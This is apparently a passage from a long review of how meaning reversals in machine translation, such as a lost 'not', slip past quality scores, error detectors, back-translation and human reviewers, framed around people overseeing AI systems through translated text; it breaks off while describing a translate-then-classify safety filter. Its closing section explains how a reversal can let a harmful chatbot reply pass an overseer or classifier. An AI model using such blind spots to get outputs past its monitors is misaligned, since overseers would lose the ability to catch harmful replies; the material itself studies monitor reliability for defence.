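In 2026, WMT added a task in which programs answer yes or no to whether a passage is free of errors. WMT counts a passage as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the annotators marked no errors, and warns that this threshold may not suit scores from other sources. To prepare for the task, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, considered more than how well a program separates good translations from bad. They show two programs that do this about equally well, but one keeps working when the threshold shifts a little and the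 other quickly gets worse. They preferred the steadier kind, even if its best result was slightly lower, because they couldn't know in advance which threshold would suit the new ratings. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) instead has an LLM list errors in three passes, merges the lists, and calls a passage error-free only if no errors remain.

A document's average score is even less useful for detecting a reversal. If one of 100 sentences is reversed and its CometKiwi score drops by 0.40, which would be a large fall, the document's average drops by 0.004. Lavie and colleagues calculated that the average CometKiwi scores of two translation systems have to differ by 0.048 for there to be an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference.

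Thellmann and colleagues suggest a more modest use for quality scores, deciding what people should review first. This requires only a ranking, but the ranking puts long, awkward passages before short, fluent ones, so a one-line rule that has lost its "not" could be near the end of the queue.

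## Detectors built to find critical errors

A critical error detector takes an original sentence and its translation and labels the translation "error" or "no error". The best detectors are right nearly every time on errors that researchers planted, but a leading detector of early 2026 found only about two-thirds of the errors that machine translators made themselves, and about a third of its alarms were false. Its developers published one overall score for all kinds of critical error, which doesn't show how many lost negations it would catch.

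### Recall, precision and MCC

Each answer from a detector falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an error that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is an error that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a correct translation that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a correct translation that it passes. Recall is the share of errors that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right:

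recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Plain accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. One of the datasets below has 951 errors in 17,280 translations, so a program that always answered "no error" would be right 94.5% of the time and find nothing. Researchers therefore usually report the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

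The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a detector that is always wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 translations contain an error, and a detector flags 195 of those 300 along with 105 of the 700 correct ones. Its recall and precision are both 65%, and its MCC is 0.50.

MCC also depends on how common errors are. A detector that finds 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct translations would have an MCC of 0.85 if either 50% or 30% of translations contained an error. Its MCC would fall to 0.66 if 5.5% did, and to 0.12 if only one in 1,000 did.

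### How the errors got into the test data

Most published results for English to German come from three datasets, and only one of them contains errors that a machine translator made by itself.

| Dataset | Texts | Source of the errors | Errors in the evaluation data | Negation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2021 | Wikipedia comments | machine translation | 300 of 1,000 | some, not labelled consistently |
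| WMT 2022 | news articles | a program, SMAUG | 951 of 17,280 | none |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 | question-and-answer sites, UK government guidance | an LLM, GPT-4o | 500 of 1,000 | 100 |

For WMT 2021, three people judged each translation and the majority decided. They used the five categories in Specia's guidelines, but the released data doesn't consistently record each error's category, so calculating recall for negation would require labelling the errors again.

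Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2022) explain in *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* that the WMT 2022 errors are artificial. The organisers took a public collection of news articles with their translations and used a program called SMAUG to damage about one in 20. SMAUG could add text, delete text, swap a name, change a number or reverse the meaning. It could reverse meanings only in English output, so the English–German data has no reversals, and a detector could get a perfect score on it without being able to recognise a lost "not".

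The Portuguese–English data from the same year does include reversals. In one published example, the Portuguese describes Chinese exporters facing weak foreign demand and fast-growing wages at home, but the damaged English has "rapidly lower domestic wages".

This dataset is not a record of real translation errors, though both detector studies described below treat it as one to some extent. One calls the dataset's labels human, and the other writes that the imbalance reflects real-world conditions. People checked the damage only in a separate test set of 500 pairs, which neither study used.

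Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) built the dataset in *SynCED-EnDe 2025* from sentences of at most 30 tokens published between August 2024 and August 2025. They translated the sentences into German with DeepL, a commercial service, then told GPT-4o to add one error of a given type to half of the translations and change nothing else. The evaluation data has 100 errors of each of five types: names, numbers, health and safety, toxicity, and negation. For negation errors, they told GPT-4o to flip either the negation or the sentiment, so some of those 100 errors may not add or remove a "not". LLMs checked every label three times, and people then checked the 1,000 evaluation pairs but not the 8,000 training pairs.

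GPT-4o also rated each evaluation pair from 1 to 5 on several scales, and these ratings suggest that how serious an error is has little to do with how easy it is to see. That would be bad news for anyone relying on a quick look, though it is an LLM's opinion and not a test of readers. Chopra and colleagues then combined the ratings into an "intricacy" score, meant to be highest for the errors that are hardest to spot:

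intricacy = 0.35(6 − O) + 0.20L + 0.20C + 0.25A

Here O runs from 1 for a very obvious error to 5 for an extremely subtle one. L is how far the error spreads through the sentence, C is how much context a reader needs, and A is how far the meaning has moved. The main term of the published formula is reversed, so it gives a very obvious error 1.75 points and an extremely subtle one 0.35. Replacing (6 − O) with O would correct this for anyone using the scores to pick out subtle reversals.

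### The 2026 comparison

*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested eleven models on all three datasets. Some were older language models trained only to classify text, such as XLM-R, and the rest were LLMs. With the short prompt, an LLM received a few lines of instructions and no examples. The fine-tuned LLMs were trained further on 171,511 labelled pairs from the datasets' training portions. The table gives the MCC for a selection of the models.

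| Detector | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, trained as a classifier | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short prompt | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

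Every detector scored worst in the WMT 2021 column, which matters most to an overseer because its errors are real. The study doesn't report recall or precision, but its F1 scores and the number of errors in the data allow a rough estimate of how the detectors performed.

| Detector on WMT 2021 | MCC | Errors found, of 300 | False alarms, of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.33 | about 195 | about 215 |
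| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 0.41 | about 160 | about 105 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | about 195 | about 105 |

The detailed prompt lists the five categories of critical error, with "don't" becoming "do" as an example, and includes an instruction to answer "no error" when uncertain. With this prompt, GPT-4o had a higher MCC and half as many false alarms, but it missed about 35 more errors. An overseer who considers a missed reversal worse than an unnecessary check might prefer the prompt with the lower MCC, or might instruct the model to answer "error" when it is uncertain.

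A detector can miss most errors when its prompt urges caution about reporting them. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an MCC of 0.34 on WMT 2021 with the short prompt and 0.20 with a detailed one that also told it to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases. Its F1 on errors fell from 0.55 to 0.17, which means it found only about one error in ten. The detailed prompt differed in several other ways, so the instruction about doubtful cases may not be the only cause.

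On WMT 2022, GPT-4o's MCC was a modest 0.55, almost entirely because of false alarms. By the same kind of calculation, it found at least 95% of the planted errors, but only about 35% of its alarms were right. Some of the false alarms may have been justified. The dataset counts a translation as correct if SMAUG didn't damage it, but news translators often leave out or rephrase things. The short prompt was to look for omissions and inaccuracies, so GPT-4o could have flagged a loose translation and had it scored as a false alarm.

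All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and a current model would probably do better on WMT 2021. How much better is hard to predict, partly because people disagree about which errors are critical. A detector that disagreed with the majority of three annotators on a borderline case would be scored as wrong, even if its label was reasonable. The data has also been public since 2021, so a newer model may have been trained on some of the answers.

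### Why planted errors are easier to find

In 2022, WMT warned entrants that its planted errors were easy to find for any program trained on errors made the same way, so it split the competition into two divisions. One allowed training on SMAUG's output, and the other allowed only ordinary human quality ratings, like those used to train the QE programs in the previous section. On the English–German development data, the organisers' own program found 90% of the errors with SMAUG training, while a QE program without it found 16%.

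The final results showed a similar gap. The best English–German entry with SMAUG training had an MCC of 0.964. The only entry without it, a system related to CometKiwi from Unbabel and its university partners, had 0.564, which corresponds to finding just under 60% of the errors. Even that figure is generous, because the organisers set the number of alarms equal to the number of errors, which an overseer never knows.

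Zerva and colleagues attribute the gap to patterns in SMAUG's output that a program can learn from enough examples. Their published examples make this plausible. In one, SMAUG deleted a mention of the head of Japan's central bank but left the comma before it: "A few observers, have suggested that China might consider tightening controls." In another, it inserted a passage that produced the phrase "current-account deficit surplus". A program that learned to notice stray commas and muddled phrases would find many planted errors without comparing the two languages, but a translator that drops a "not" seldom leaves such traces.

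SynCED-EnDe needs a different explanation, because LLMs did extremely well on it with no training. Chopra and colleagues credit its balanced labels and careful annotation, but balance can't be the reason, at least for the LLMs that received only a prompt. GPT-4o's MCC was 0.33 on WMT 2021, where errors make up 30% of the data, and 0.95 on SynCED-EnDe, where they make up 50%. A detector with fixed recall and a fixed false alarm rate would have almost the same MCC at either proportion.

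The annotation is a more likely cause. LLMs checked the labels in three rounds, which would tend to make the labels match what LLMs can detect. An error too subtle for the checkers might have ended up with a different label, although people made the final decision on the evaluation pairs. Llama 3.3 70B did just as well as GPT-4o, so the fact that GPT-4o generated the errors can't explain much of its performance.

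The errors are probably easier to spot, too. To follow the instruction, GPT-4o only had to take a short, correct German sentence and add or remove a "nicht". Hossain and colleagues found that machine translators lose negations in harder places, such as the two letters at the end of a Turkish verb, or a Lithuanian adjective meaning "acquitting". A detector that relies on language skills similar to the translator's may well have trouble with the same sentences. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on the dataset that GPT-4o's errors may not fully represent natural ones.

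### How many negation errors a good score can hide

Negation makes up a fifth of the errors in SynCED-EnDe, so a detector can miss negation errors often and still score well. One that caught all 400 other errors, raised no false alarms and missed every negation error would have an MCC of 0.82. XLM-R-large scored 0.81, and although its mistakes surely didn't follow this exact pattern, the score alone can't rule it out.

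The same reasoning sets a minimum recall for the better detectors. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored an MCC of 0.94, which means it missed at most about 31 errors. If all 31 were negation errors, its recall on negation would be 69%. For Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.96, the worst case is about 80%. Their actual recall on the 100 negation errors is probably higher, but Chopra and colleagues don't report it.

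Only *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results by error type, and it describes them briefly, without figures. It tested models small enough to run on a laptop. The smallest models, with 350 million and 600 million parameters, mostly missed wrong numbers and names. Two models with about a billion parameters handled those better but still made mistakes on subtle changes of sentiment, the type that includes negation. The largest, Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters, reportedly had high recall on every type.

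Small models are attractive for oversight because they can run on the overseer's own machine, which keeps confidential text there. Sending an AI company's internal reports to an outside service for checking could be a security problem. On a laptop, Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters took about a quarter of a second per translation, and Qwen took about 2.4 seconds. After fine-tuning, the two models had MCCs of 0.38 and 0.39 on WMT 2021, a little better than GPT-4o with the short prompt. Without fine-tuning, most of the small models were close to guessing.

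Some of the study's other scores can't be right. On SynCED-EnDe, it reports that fine-tuned Gemma has an F1 of 0.98 for errors and 0.81 for correct translations. With 500 examples of each, an F1 of 0.98 for errors allows at most about 25 mistakes in total, so the F1 for correct translations would have to be at least 0.97. The study's rankings of the small models on that dataset therefore need checking before anyone uses them to choose a model.

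### Asking only whether a clause is negated

A detector that looks for five kinds of error has to decide which errors are critical, and people disagree about that. An overseer who is mainly worried about reversals can ask an LLM a narrower question. For the safety rule in French, the overseer would ask whether the main clause of "L'opérateur doit désactiver le journal de sécurité" is affirmative or negated. The answer is "affirmative", but the English rule is negated, and this mismatch triggers an alarm.

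Nguyen and colleagues used an LLM judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, to answer this kind of question when labelling polarity. They instructed it to accept any form of negation, including prefixes such as "un-". They had three people check some of its labels to see whether they could trust it.

The check used 1,728 translations, 432 for each of four languages, whose polarity the researchers had tried to reverse by changing the activations of a small Gemma model. The judge was given the original and two unlabeled translations, one normal and one altered. It reported the polarity of each and whether they otherwise described the same event. People independently judged whether the alteration had reversed the meaning without changing anything else. The judge's verdict matched theirs in 93.7% of cases.

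That figure sounds better than it is, because most of the alterations had worked. The published numbers imply these approximate counts:

| | People: clean reversal | People: not a clean reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: clean reversal | 1,521 | 106 |
| Judge: not a clean reversal | 3 | 98 |

A judge that approved every alteration would have agreed with people about 88% of the time. The MCC for these counts is about 0.66. Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61.

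The most encouraging result for an overseer is that the judge missed only 3 of more than 1,500 real reversals. But it approved about half of the 204 alterations that people had rejected. A person might have rejected an alteration because the meaning hadn't reversed, or because it had reversed but something else had changed too. The published results don't separate these two cases, so we can't tell from them how often the judge saw a reversal that wasn't there.

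An overseer's task also differs from this check in ways that probably make it harder. The judge could compare the altered translation with a normal one, while an overseer has only the original and a single translation. The reversals came from altering a model's activations, and like GPT-4o's planted errors, they may be easier to spot than natural ones. Nearly nine in ten cases in the check were real reversals, whereas very few ordinary translations reverse the meaning.

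The judge also labelled the models' unaltered translations, which gives some idea of how often it raises false alarms on ordinary text. The 97% and 93% polarity scores reported earlier come from those labels. Even if every failure was a false alarm, the judge's false-alarm rate was at most 3% for translations out of English and 7% for translations into English.

A simpler program, which looked for negation words and checked that the rest of the sentence was similar, agreed with people on 96.5% of 800 very short sentences, such as "He is not happy with the price". It made the opposite kind of mistake, missing 27 real reversals and wrongly accepting only one. The program needs very little computing power, but it would do worse on sentences that express negation less directly.

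The narrow question can't catch the reversals described earlier that leave the main clause's polarity intact, such as "need not" for "must not". An overseer could ask further questions about each rule, such as who has to do what and whether the rule forbids, requires or permits it. Each extra question would catch more kinds of reversal but also add its own false alarms.

### How many alarms would be real

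False alarms matter so much because reversals are rare. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 is reversed, as would happen if a tenth of the sentences were negated and the translator reversed 1% of those. Suppose also that a detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of good translations. Among 100,000 sentences, it would flag 90 of the 100 reversed ones and 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, would be real.

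In general, if b is the share of sentences that are reversed, r is the recall and f is the share of good translations that the detector flags, then

share of alarms that are real = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The table shows how this changes for a detector with 90% recall.

| Reversed sentences | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% |
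| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

When a translation system makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the detector's alarms are real. If one sentence in 1,000 is reversed, the detector has to wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of correct translations for half of its alarms to be real. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 15% of the correct translations in WMT 2021. Its recall for critical errors in general was 65%. If it caught reversals at the same rate, about one alarm in 230 would be a reversal. Some of the other alarms would be for wrong names or numbers, which an overseer would also want to know about.

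A detector can still save a lot of work when 98% of its alarms are false. In the example with 90% recall and 5% false alarms, someone who reads both languages would have to check about 57 flagged sentences to find each reversal, compared with about 1,000 sentences chosen at random. Only about one in 9,500 of the unflagged sentences would be reversed. The alarms are much less useful to an overseer with no bilingual help, because an alarm raises the chance that a sentence is reversed only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

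Running a second detector on the flagged sentences would reduce false alarms. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 real reversals and about 250 of the 4,995 false alarms, so about a quarter of the remaining alarms would be real. But the two detectors together would miss 19 reversals in 100 instead of 10. Their mistakes also probably wouldn't be fully independent, since two LLMs that learned from similar text are likely to misread some of the same sentences.

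## What readers notice when they cannot read the original

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested the Palestinian man from Saadany and Orăsan's example, a construction worker who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, on suspicion of incitement. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, reported that the officers had mistakenly relied on an incorrect automatic translation and thought he had written "Hurt them". They released him soon afterwards.

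Facebook's software had translated "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The post included a photo of the man beside a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked. According to The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'*, the bulldozer especially worried the police because Palestinians had used bulldozers in earlier attacks. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, though this would have taken a few seconds.

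Most of these details come from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The police confirmed only the mistaken arrest and the release, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*.

The photo also contained a hint that the translation was wrong. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* describes the man as smiling and holding a cup of coffee and a cigarette, which goes better with "good morning" than with a threat. Comparing the Hebrew and English translations would not have helped, because both were threatening. Like someone reading a reversed sentence, the officers had a translation that read normally and seemed to fit the circumstances, although this error was not strictly a reversal because a greeting isn't the opposite of a threat.

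### Why fluent translations convince people

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which is how well a translation reads, from adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning it keeps. People who can't read the original can judge fluency, but they can only guess at adequacy from whether the text makes sense, and a translation that drops a "not" usually reads just as well.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier findings about fluency. A 2018 pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat found that fluency errors damaged people's trust in machine translation more than adequacy errors did. In 2022, Robertson and Díaz found that people use fluency as a shortcut for judging a translation's overall quality.

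Xiao and colleagues ran an experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., and analysed the answers of 452 visitors. The visitors had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. Each visitor saw four of her messages in Spanish with an English translation. For each message, they rated the translation, chose which of two photos matched the Spanish and said how confident they were. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

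The first and last translations were correct. The two in the middle contained errors, and each visitor saw only one type, assigned at random.

| Type of error | What the Spanish means | Machine's English | Which photo the English suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | I looked at a string instrument in a display case | "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" | the right one |
| Wrong meaning, harmless | I went up to the third floor | "Take it to the third floor" | the right one |
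| Wrong meaning, misleading | I saw a story come to life | "I saw history come to life" | the wrong one, of a historical speech |

The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all three types of error, and misleading translations had no significant effect on their choice of photo. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed the awkward wording but neither kind of wrong meaning. The 63 who knew none didn't reliably notice any of the errors, even the awkward wording, which other English speakers had spotted when the researchers tested the sentences beforehand. That last result is surprising, but the small sample may explain it, since only about 21 of these visitors saw each type of error.

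Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong photo significantly more often when the translation was misleading. The study's main estimate implies that a misleading translation cut the odds of a correct choice to about a ninth, so someone who would otherwise have been right nine times in ten would be right about half the time. The type of error had no significant effect on confidence, and misled visitors were about as sure of their choices as the others.

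Xiao and colleagues also asked people how willing they were to use the translator again, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.81 after awkward wording, 2.90 after misleading errors and 3.00 after harmless changes of meaning. The first two averages were significantly lower than the third. The visitors knew about the misleading errors because they had just learned that they had chosen the wrong photo. An overseer who reads a reversed sentence seldom gets such feedback, so the error may not lower their trust.

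The researchers conclude that people who didn't know Spanish often relied on bad translations because they couldn't assess them, not because they believed them. Visitors who saw misleading errors were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, but comparing didn't help those who knew little Spanish.

### How back-translation works

Back-translation gives people two texts in the same language to compare. For example, a translator puts the English safety rule into French, and then another translator, or the same program, is given only the French and translates it back into English. If the French has lost its "ne" and "pas", an accurate back-translation will lack the "not", and the overseer can see the error by comparing it with the original rule.

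Back-translation only works for text that starts in a language the overseer reads. The Israeli officers had a Hebrew translation of an Arabic original, and translating it back would have given them a second Arabic text that they couldn't read either.

A program can do the comparing instead. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tests this by translating English versions of Pali texts back into Pali and measuring how many short sequences of characters match the original. In a sample of 3,000 translations chosen to contain many errors, reviewing the 20% with the worst scores would have caught 67% of the major errors. A simpler score, based mainly on how unusual the Pali passage was, caught 71%, and adding back-translation raised this only to 72.5%. Character matching also has the same weakness with reversals as BLEU's word matching.

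### The return trip can repair an error

A back-translator may write what the original probably said instead of what the faulty translation says. The overseer then sees a perfect match and approves the faulty translation.

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) measured this with operator manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages. Programs planted one error in each test passage, for example by removing a negation or changing "must" to "should". EuroLLM, a small LLM with 1.7 billion parameters, then translated the faulty passages back into English. Oksanen tested the model as released and again after training it further on other manuals from the same manufacturer.

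| Planted error | Still visible, original model | Still visible, after training on manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Removed negation | 85% | 66% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 70% | 60% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% |

The remaining errors had either disappeared or turned into garbled text that showed neither version. In one example, the English manual says that used oil "must be collected and disposed of", and the planted error weakened the Estonian "must" to "should". The trained model returned "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company", without the error.

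Oksanen attributes this to the model having learned how manuals usually sound. In 40% of the training examples where the English contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful translation of the foreign text would not have contained one, often because the foreign text used a plain command. The model therefore learned to write "must" in English regardless of the foreign text. It also hid more errors in passages that resembled its training material. Its average COMET score for translation quality rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so someone who chose a back-translator by that score would have picked the one that hid more errors.

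An AI company might well train a translator on its own policies to get the terminology right. If the same thing happened, that translator would be a bad choice for checking those policies, though nobody has tested this.

Oksanen also trained the same small model to compare the English with the foreign text directly, without back-translation. This version flagged 98% of the removed negations. But when he checked 20 of its alarms on real Finnish translations, only one pointed to a real difference.

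Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, ran a similar test with general-purpose software. They took trusted translations of English sentences about COVID-19 in five languages and told GPT-4o to reverse their meaning by changing a negation or replacing a word with its opposite. Google Translate then turned the altered translations back into English. GPT-4 judged that the error was still identifiable in 90% of cases on average, from 86% for Tagalog to 94% for Hindi. The remaining 10% is close to Oksanen's 15% for removed negations with the untrained model. Both studies used planted errors, which may survive back-translation more easily than natural ones.

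A matching pair of mistakes can also hide an error, as with the German "muss nicht".

### The return trip can add an error

The opposite failure is a false alarm. The French rule may be correct, but if the second translation drops the "not", the overseer rejects a good translation.

A round trip tests two translations at once, so a mistranslation can come from either leg. *SemMT* (2020), which presents a method for testing translation software, examined 500 round trips between English and Chinese and found 265 mistranslations, each of which had to be traced to its leg by hand. The paper also tried to automate this by comparing how similar the sentences usually are on each leg, but how well that worked depended on the similarity measure and the direction.

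An overseer who can't read French can't do this by hand. Translating the French back into English again with a different program would help a little, because two programs are less likely to drop the same word by chance. If both give "must disable", the error is probably in the French, although both programs could have mistranslated the same phrase.

### Physicians and discharge instructions

In Zouhar, Novák and colleagues' (2021) *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, people translated English text into Czech or Estonian with software that could show them a back-translation into English. The back-translation made them more confident in their translations, but the translations were objectively no better.

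Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested a decision with more at stake. They used Google Translate's Chinese versions of 28 English sentences from emergency department discharge instructions. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated how much harm each could do. The researchers had picked sentences likely to cause trouble, so these proportions don't reflect ordinary use.

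The participants were 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. For each of 28 sentences, they decided whether to give the Chinese version to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They first did this without help. Then they judged the same sentences again, 35 physicians with a back-translation and 30 with a rating from a QE program. The program's numerical score was shown as one of three statements: the translation's meaning was consistent with the original, the translation kept most of the meaning, or it kept only some of the meaning.

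Mehandru and colleagues scored each decision by dividing the person's confidence rating by 5, and made the score negative if the decision was wrong. The average score is higher when people are confident in their right decisions and cautious in their wrong ones. Expressed as a percentage, it runs from −100 to 100. The QE group's average rose from 11.2 without help to 19.6 with it. The back-translation group's average went from 7.9 to 8.6, which is not a significant change.

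However, the back-translation group did much better on the harmful translations. The table shows the share of physicians who decided correctly on some of the sentences.

| English sentence, shortened | Harm rating | With back-translation | With QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of epilepsy and changes to medication | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | high | 94% | 53% |
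| The surgeons drained your knee | high | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | moderate | 89% | 40% |
| You may take Norco for pain, but do not drink or drive | moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | mild | 31% | 23% |

The QE verdicts help to explain the gap. Of the nine translations that could do moderate harm or worse, the program rated two as consistent with the original and five as keeping most of its meaning, and gave only two the lowest verdict. A physician who trusted the program would therefore have handed out most of the nine.

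The back-translation group's success may have come partly from general suspicion, since a physician who rejected every translation would catch all the harmful ones but withhold the good ones too. The QE group did better on adequate translations, which suggests that rough wording in the back-translations discouraged physicians from using some good translations. Mehandru and colleagues regard back-translation and QE as complementary and suggest combining them.

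With back-translation, physicians did worse on the last two sentences in the table, which contain prohibitions, than on the others. The study doesn't include the Chinese versions or their back-translations, so it's unclear whether the prohibitions were the problem.

### Four kinds of help compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, gave English speakers with little or no Spanish a similar choice. They had to imagine a Spanish-speaking neighbour who needed official advice about COVID-19, and decide whether each Spanish translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first. There were 20 sentences, and bilingual annotators had judged half of the translations safe. The 72 participants in the analysis first decided without help and then decided again with one of four kinds:

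- *Error highlights* coloured the suspicious words in the Spanish text.
- *An LLM explanation* described the translation's quality in one or two sentences.
- *A back-translation* came from Google Translate.
- *A question table* listed questions about the English sentence, with answers drawn from the original and from the back-translation. Matching answers were orange and differing ones were blue.

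| Help | Right before help | Right after help | Flawed translations caught | Good translations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all participants | 62% | – | 51% | 73% |
| Error highlights | 59% | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| LLM explanation | 63% | 69% | 68% | 71% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 62% | 81% |
| Question table | 66% | 77% | 69% | 85% |

Without help, people caught about half of the flawed translations, roughly what they would have caught by guessing. All the improvements in overall accuracy were statistically significant except the one from error highlights. Highlights on Spanish words meant little to people who couldn't read Spanish, and some participants complained about this. Highlights also seem ill-suited to catching a lost negation, because a missing word can't be highlighted.

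LLM explanations helped people catch flawed translations but also led them to reject more good ones. People shown these explanations switched from accepting a good translation to rejecting it 31 times, and from rejecting one to accepting it only 24 times. People shown back-translations switched to rejecting a good translation 10 times and to accepting one 31 times. Back-translation improved decisions about both good and flawed translations, which counts against the idea that it only makes people suspicious, at least for simple Spanish sentences.

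The question table had the best overall result, significantly better than highlights or explanations but not significantly better than back-translation. People who had the table would still have shared 31% of the flawed translations without review.

### Checking a translation with questions

The question table uses AskQE, the method from the researchers' other study. It works in four steps:

1. An LLM lists the separate facts in the original sentence, and a second program removes any that contradict the sentence.
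2. An LLM uses the sentence and the facts to write questions, usually three or four.
3. The LLM answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
4. A person or a program compares the two sets of answers.

If D₁ to D_N are the similarities between the paired answers to N questions, the sentence's score is their average:

score = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N) / N

In the test with altered COVID-19 translations, reversals had an average similarity score of 0.50 when similarity was measured by shared words. This was the lowest score among the eight kinds of planted error, while spelling mistakes scored 0.82. Scores differed much less for natural errors in a collection of biomedical translations, from 0.74 for translations whose worst error was trivial to 0.69 for those with a critical error.

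Ki and colleagues also ran a simulation, with no human participants, of a user who accepts or rejects each of the biomedical translations according to its score. Decisions based on AskQE matched those based on professional translators' error ratings 76% of the time, versus 69% for decisions based on a score that compared the back-translation with the original.

Whether the questions expose a reversal depends on how the LLM phrases them. For the safety rule, it might ask, "What must the operator not disable?" The correct answer, based on the original, is "the safety log". An LLM that reads the faulty back-translation, "The operator must disable the safety log", may well give the same answer, because the question already contains the "not". If the question were "May the operator disable the safety log?", the answer would be "no" based on the original and "yes" based on the back-translation.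 In the COVID-19 test, only 15.7% of the questions asked whether something was true. It seems sensible for an overseer to tell the LLM to write a yes-or-no question for every prohibition and permission, though the study didn't test this.

AskQE also depends on back-translation, so it misses any error that back-translation corrects. Ki and colleagues tried answering the questions directly from the foreign text, but this was worse at telling critical errors from minor ones. They used open models released in 2024 that work best in English. A current LLM would probably do better and might make back-translation unnecessary.

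### From lay users to trained reviewers

None of the three user studies counted reversals separately. The museum study's 16 messages included no lost or added negation, and the physician study sorted errors by the harm they could do. *Should I Share this Translation?* comes closest, because six of its ten flawed translations contained a changed negation or a word replaced by its opposite, but its results combine all ten. People with the question table caught 69% of the ten. If they caught all of the other four, they caught only 48% of these six. AskQE and INVAR-Agri report results for reversals, but in both, mainly programs judged whether the error was visible.

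A reversal might be easy to notice when "must not disable" and "must disable" appear side by side, but harder to notice in the middle of a long paragraph. One participant who used the question table said it had revealed "small but seriously important words" that they had missed.

The physicians are probably the closest match to trained reviewers of AI systems, since they knew the subject but not the language. But subject knowledge helps a reader catch a reversed sentence only when the sentence is implausible, and many rules would make sense with or without the "not".

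Reviewers also encounter errors much less often than the studies' participants did. Roughly half the translations in the physician and COVID-19 studies were flawed, and people who expect errors look for them. A reviewer who encounters one reversal in 1,000 sentences may well stop looking carefully, but none of the three studies tested this.

The direction of translation also matters. The physicians and the English speakers in the COVID-19 study had the original in their own language, as an overseer does with rules or test questions written in English. An overseer who reads an English translation of what an AI system wrote in Telugu is more like the museum visitors. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation would not suit people who can read only the translation.

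Knowing some of the original language isn't a dependable safeguard either. Most of the museum visitors knew some Spanish, but as a group they still failed to notice when a fluent English sentence had the wrong meaning. A company that counts a reviewer's school Spanish as bilingual review could be more confident than the police were in 2017 while making the same mistake.

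## Overseeing AI systems through translated text

A lost negation can hide a harmful output as well as make a harmless one look harmful. Suppose a chatbot tells a Telugu speaker with chest pain, "You don't need to see a doctor." If the English translation drops the negation, the overseer reads "You need to see a doctor" and approves a dangerous reply.

### Safety classifiers that read translations

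A safety classifier is a program that labels text as safe or unsafe, so that a company can block the unsafe text or send it to a reviewer. Developers have far more labelled examples in English than in most other languages, so some translate all text into English before classifying it.

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, describe a system that does this for 132 languages. It has three parts:

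1. A language detector identifies the language. English text goes straight to the third part.
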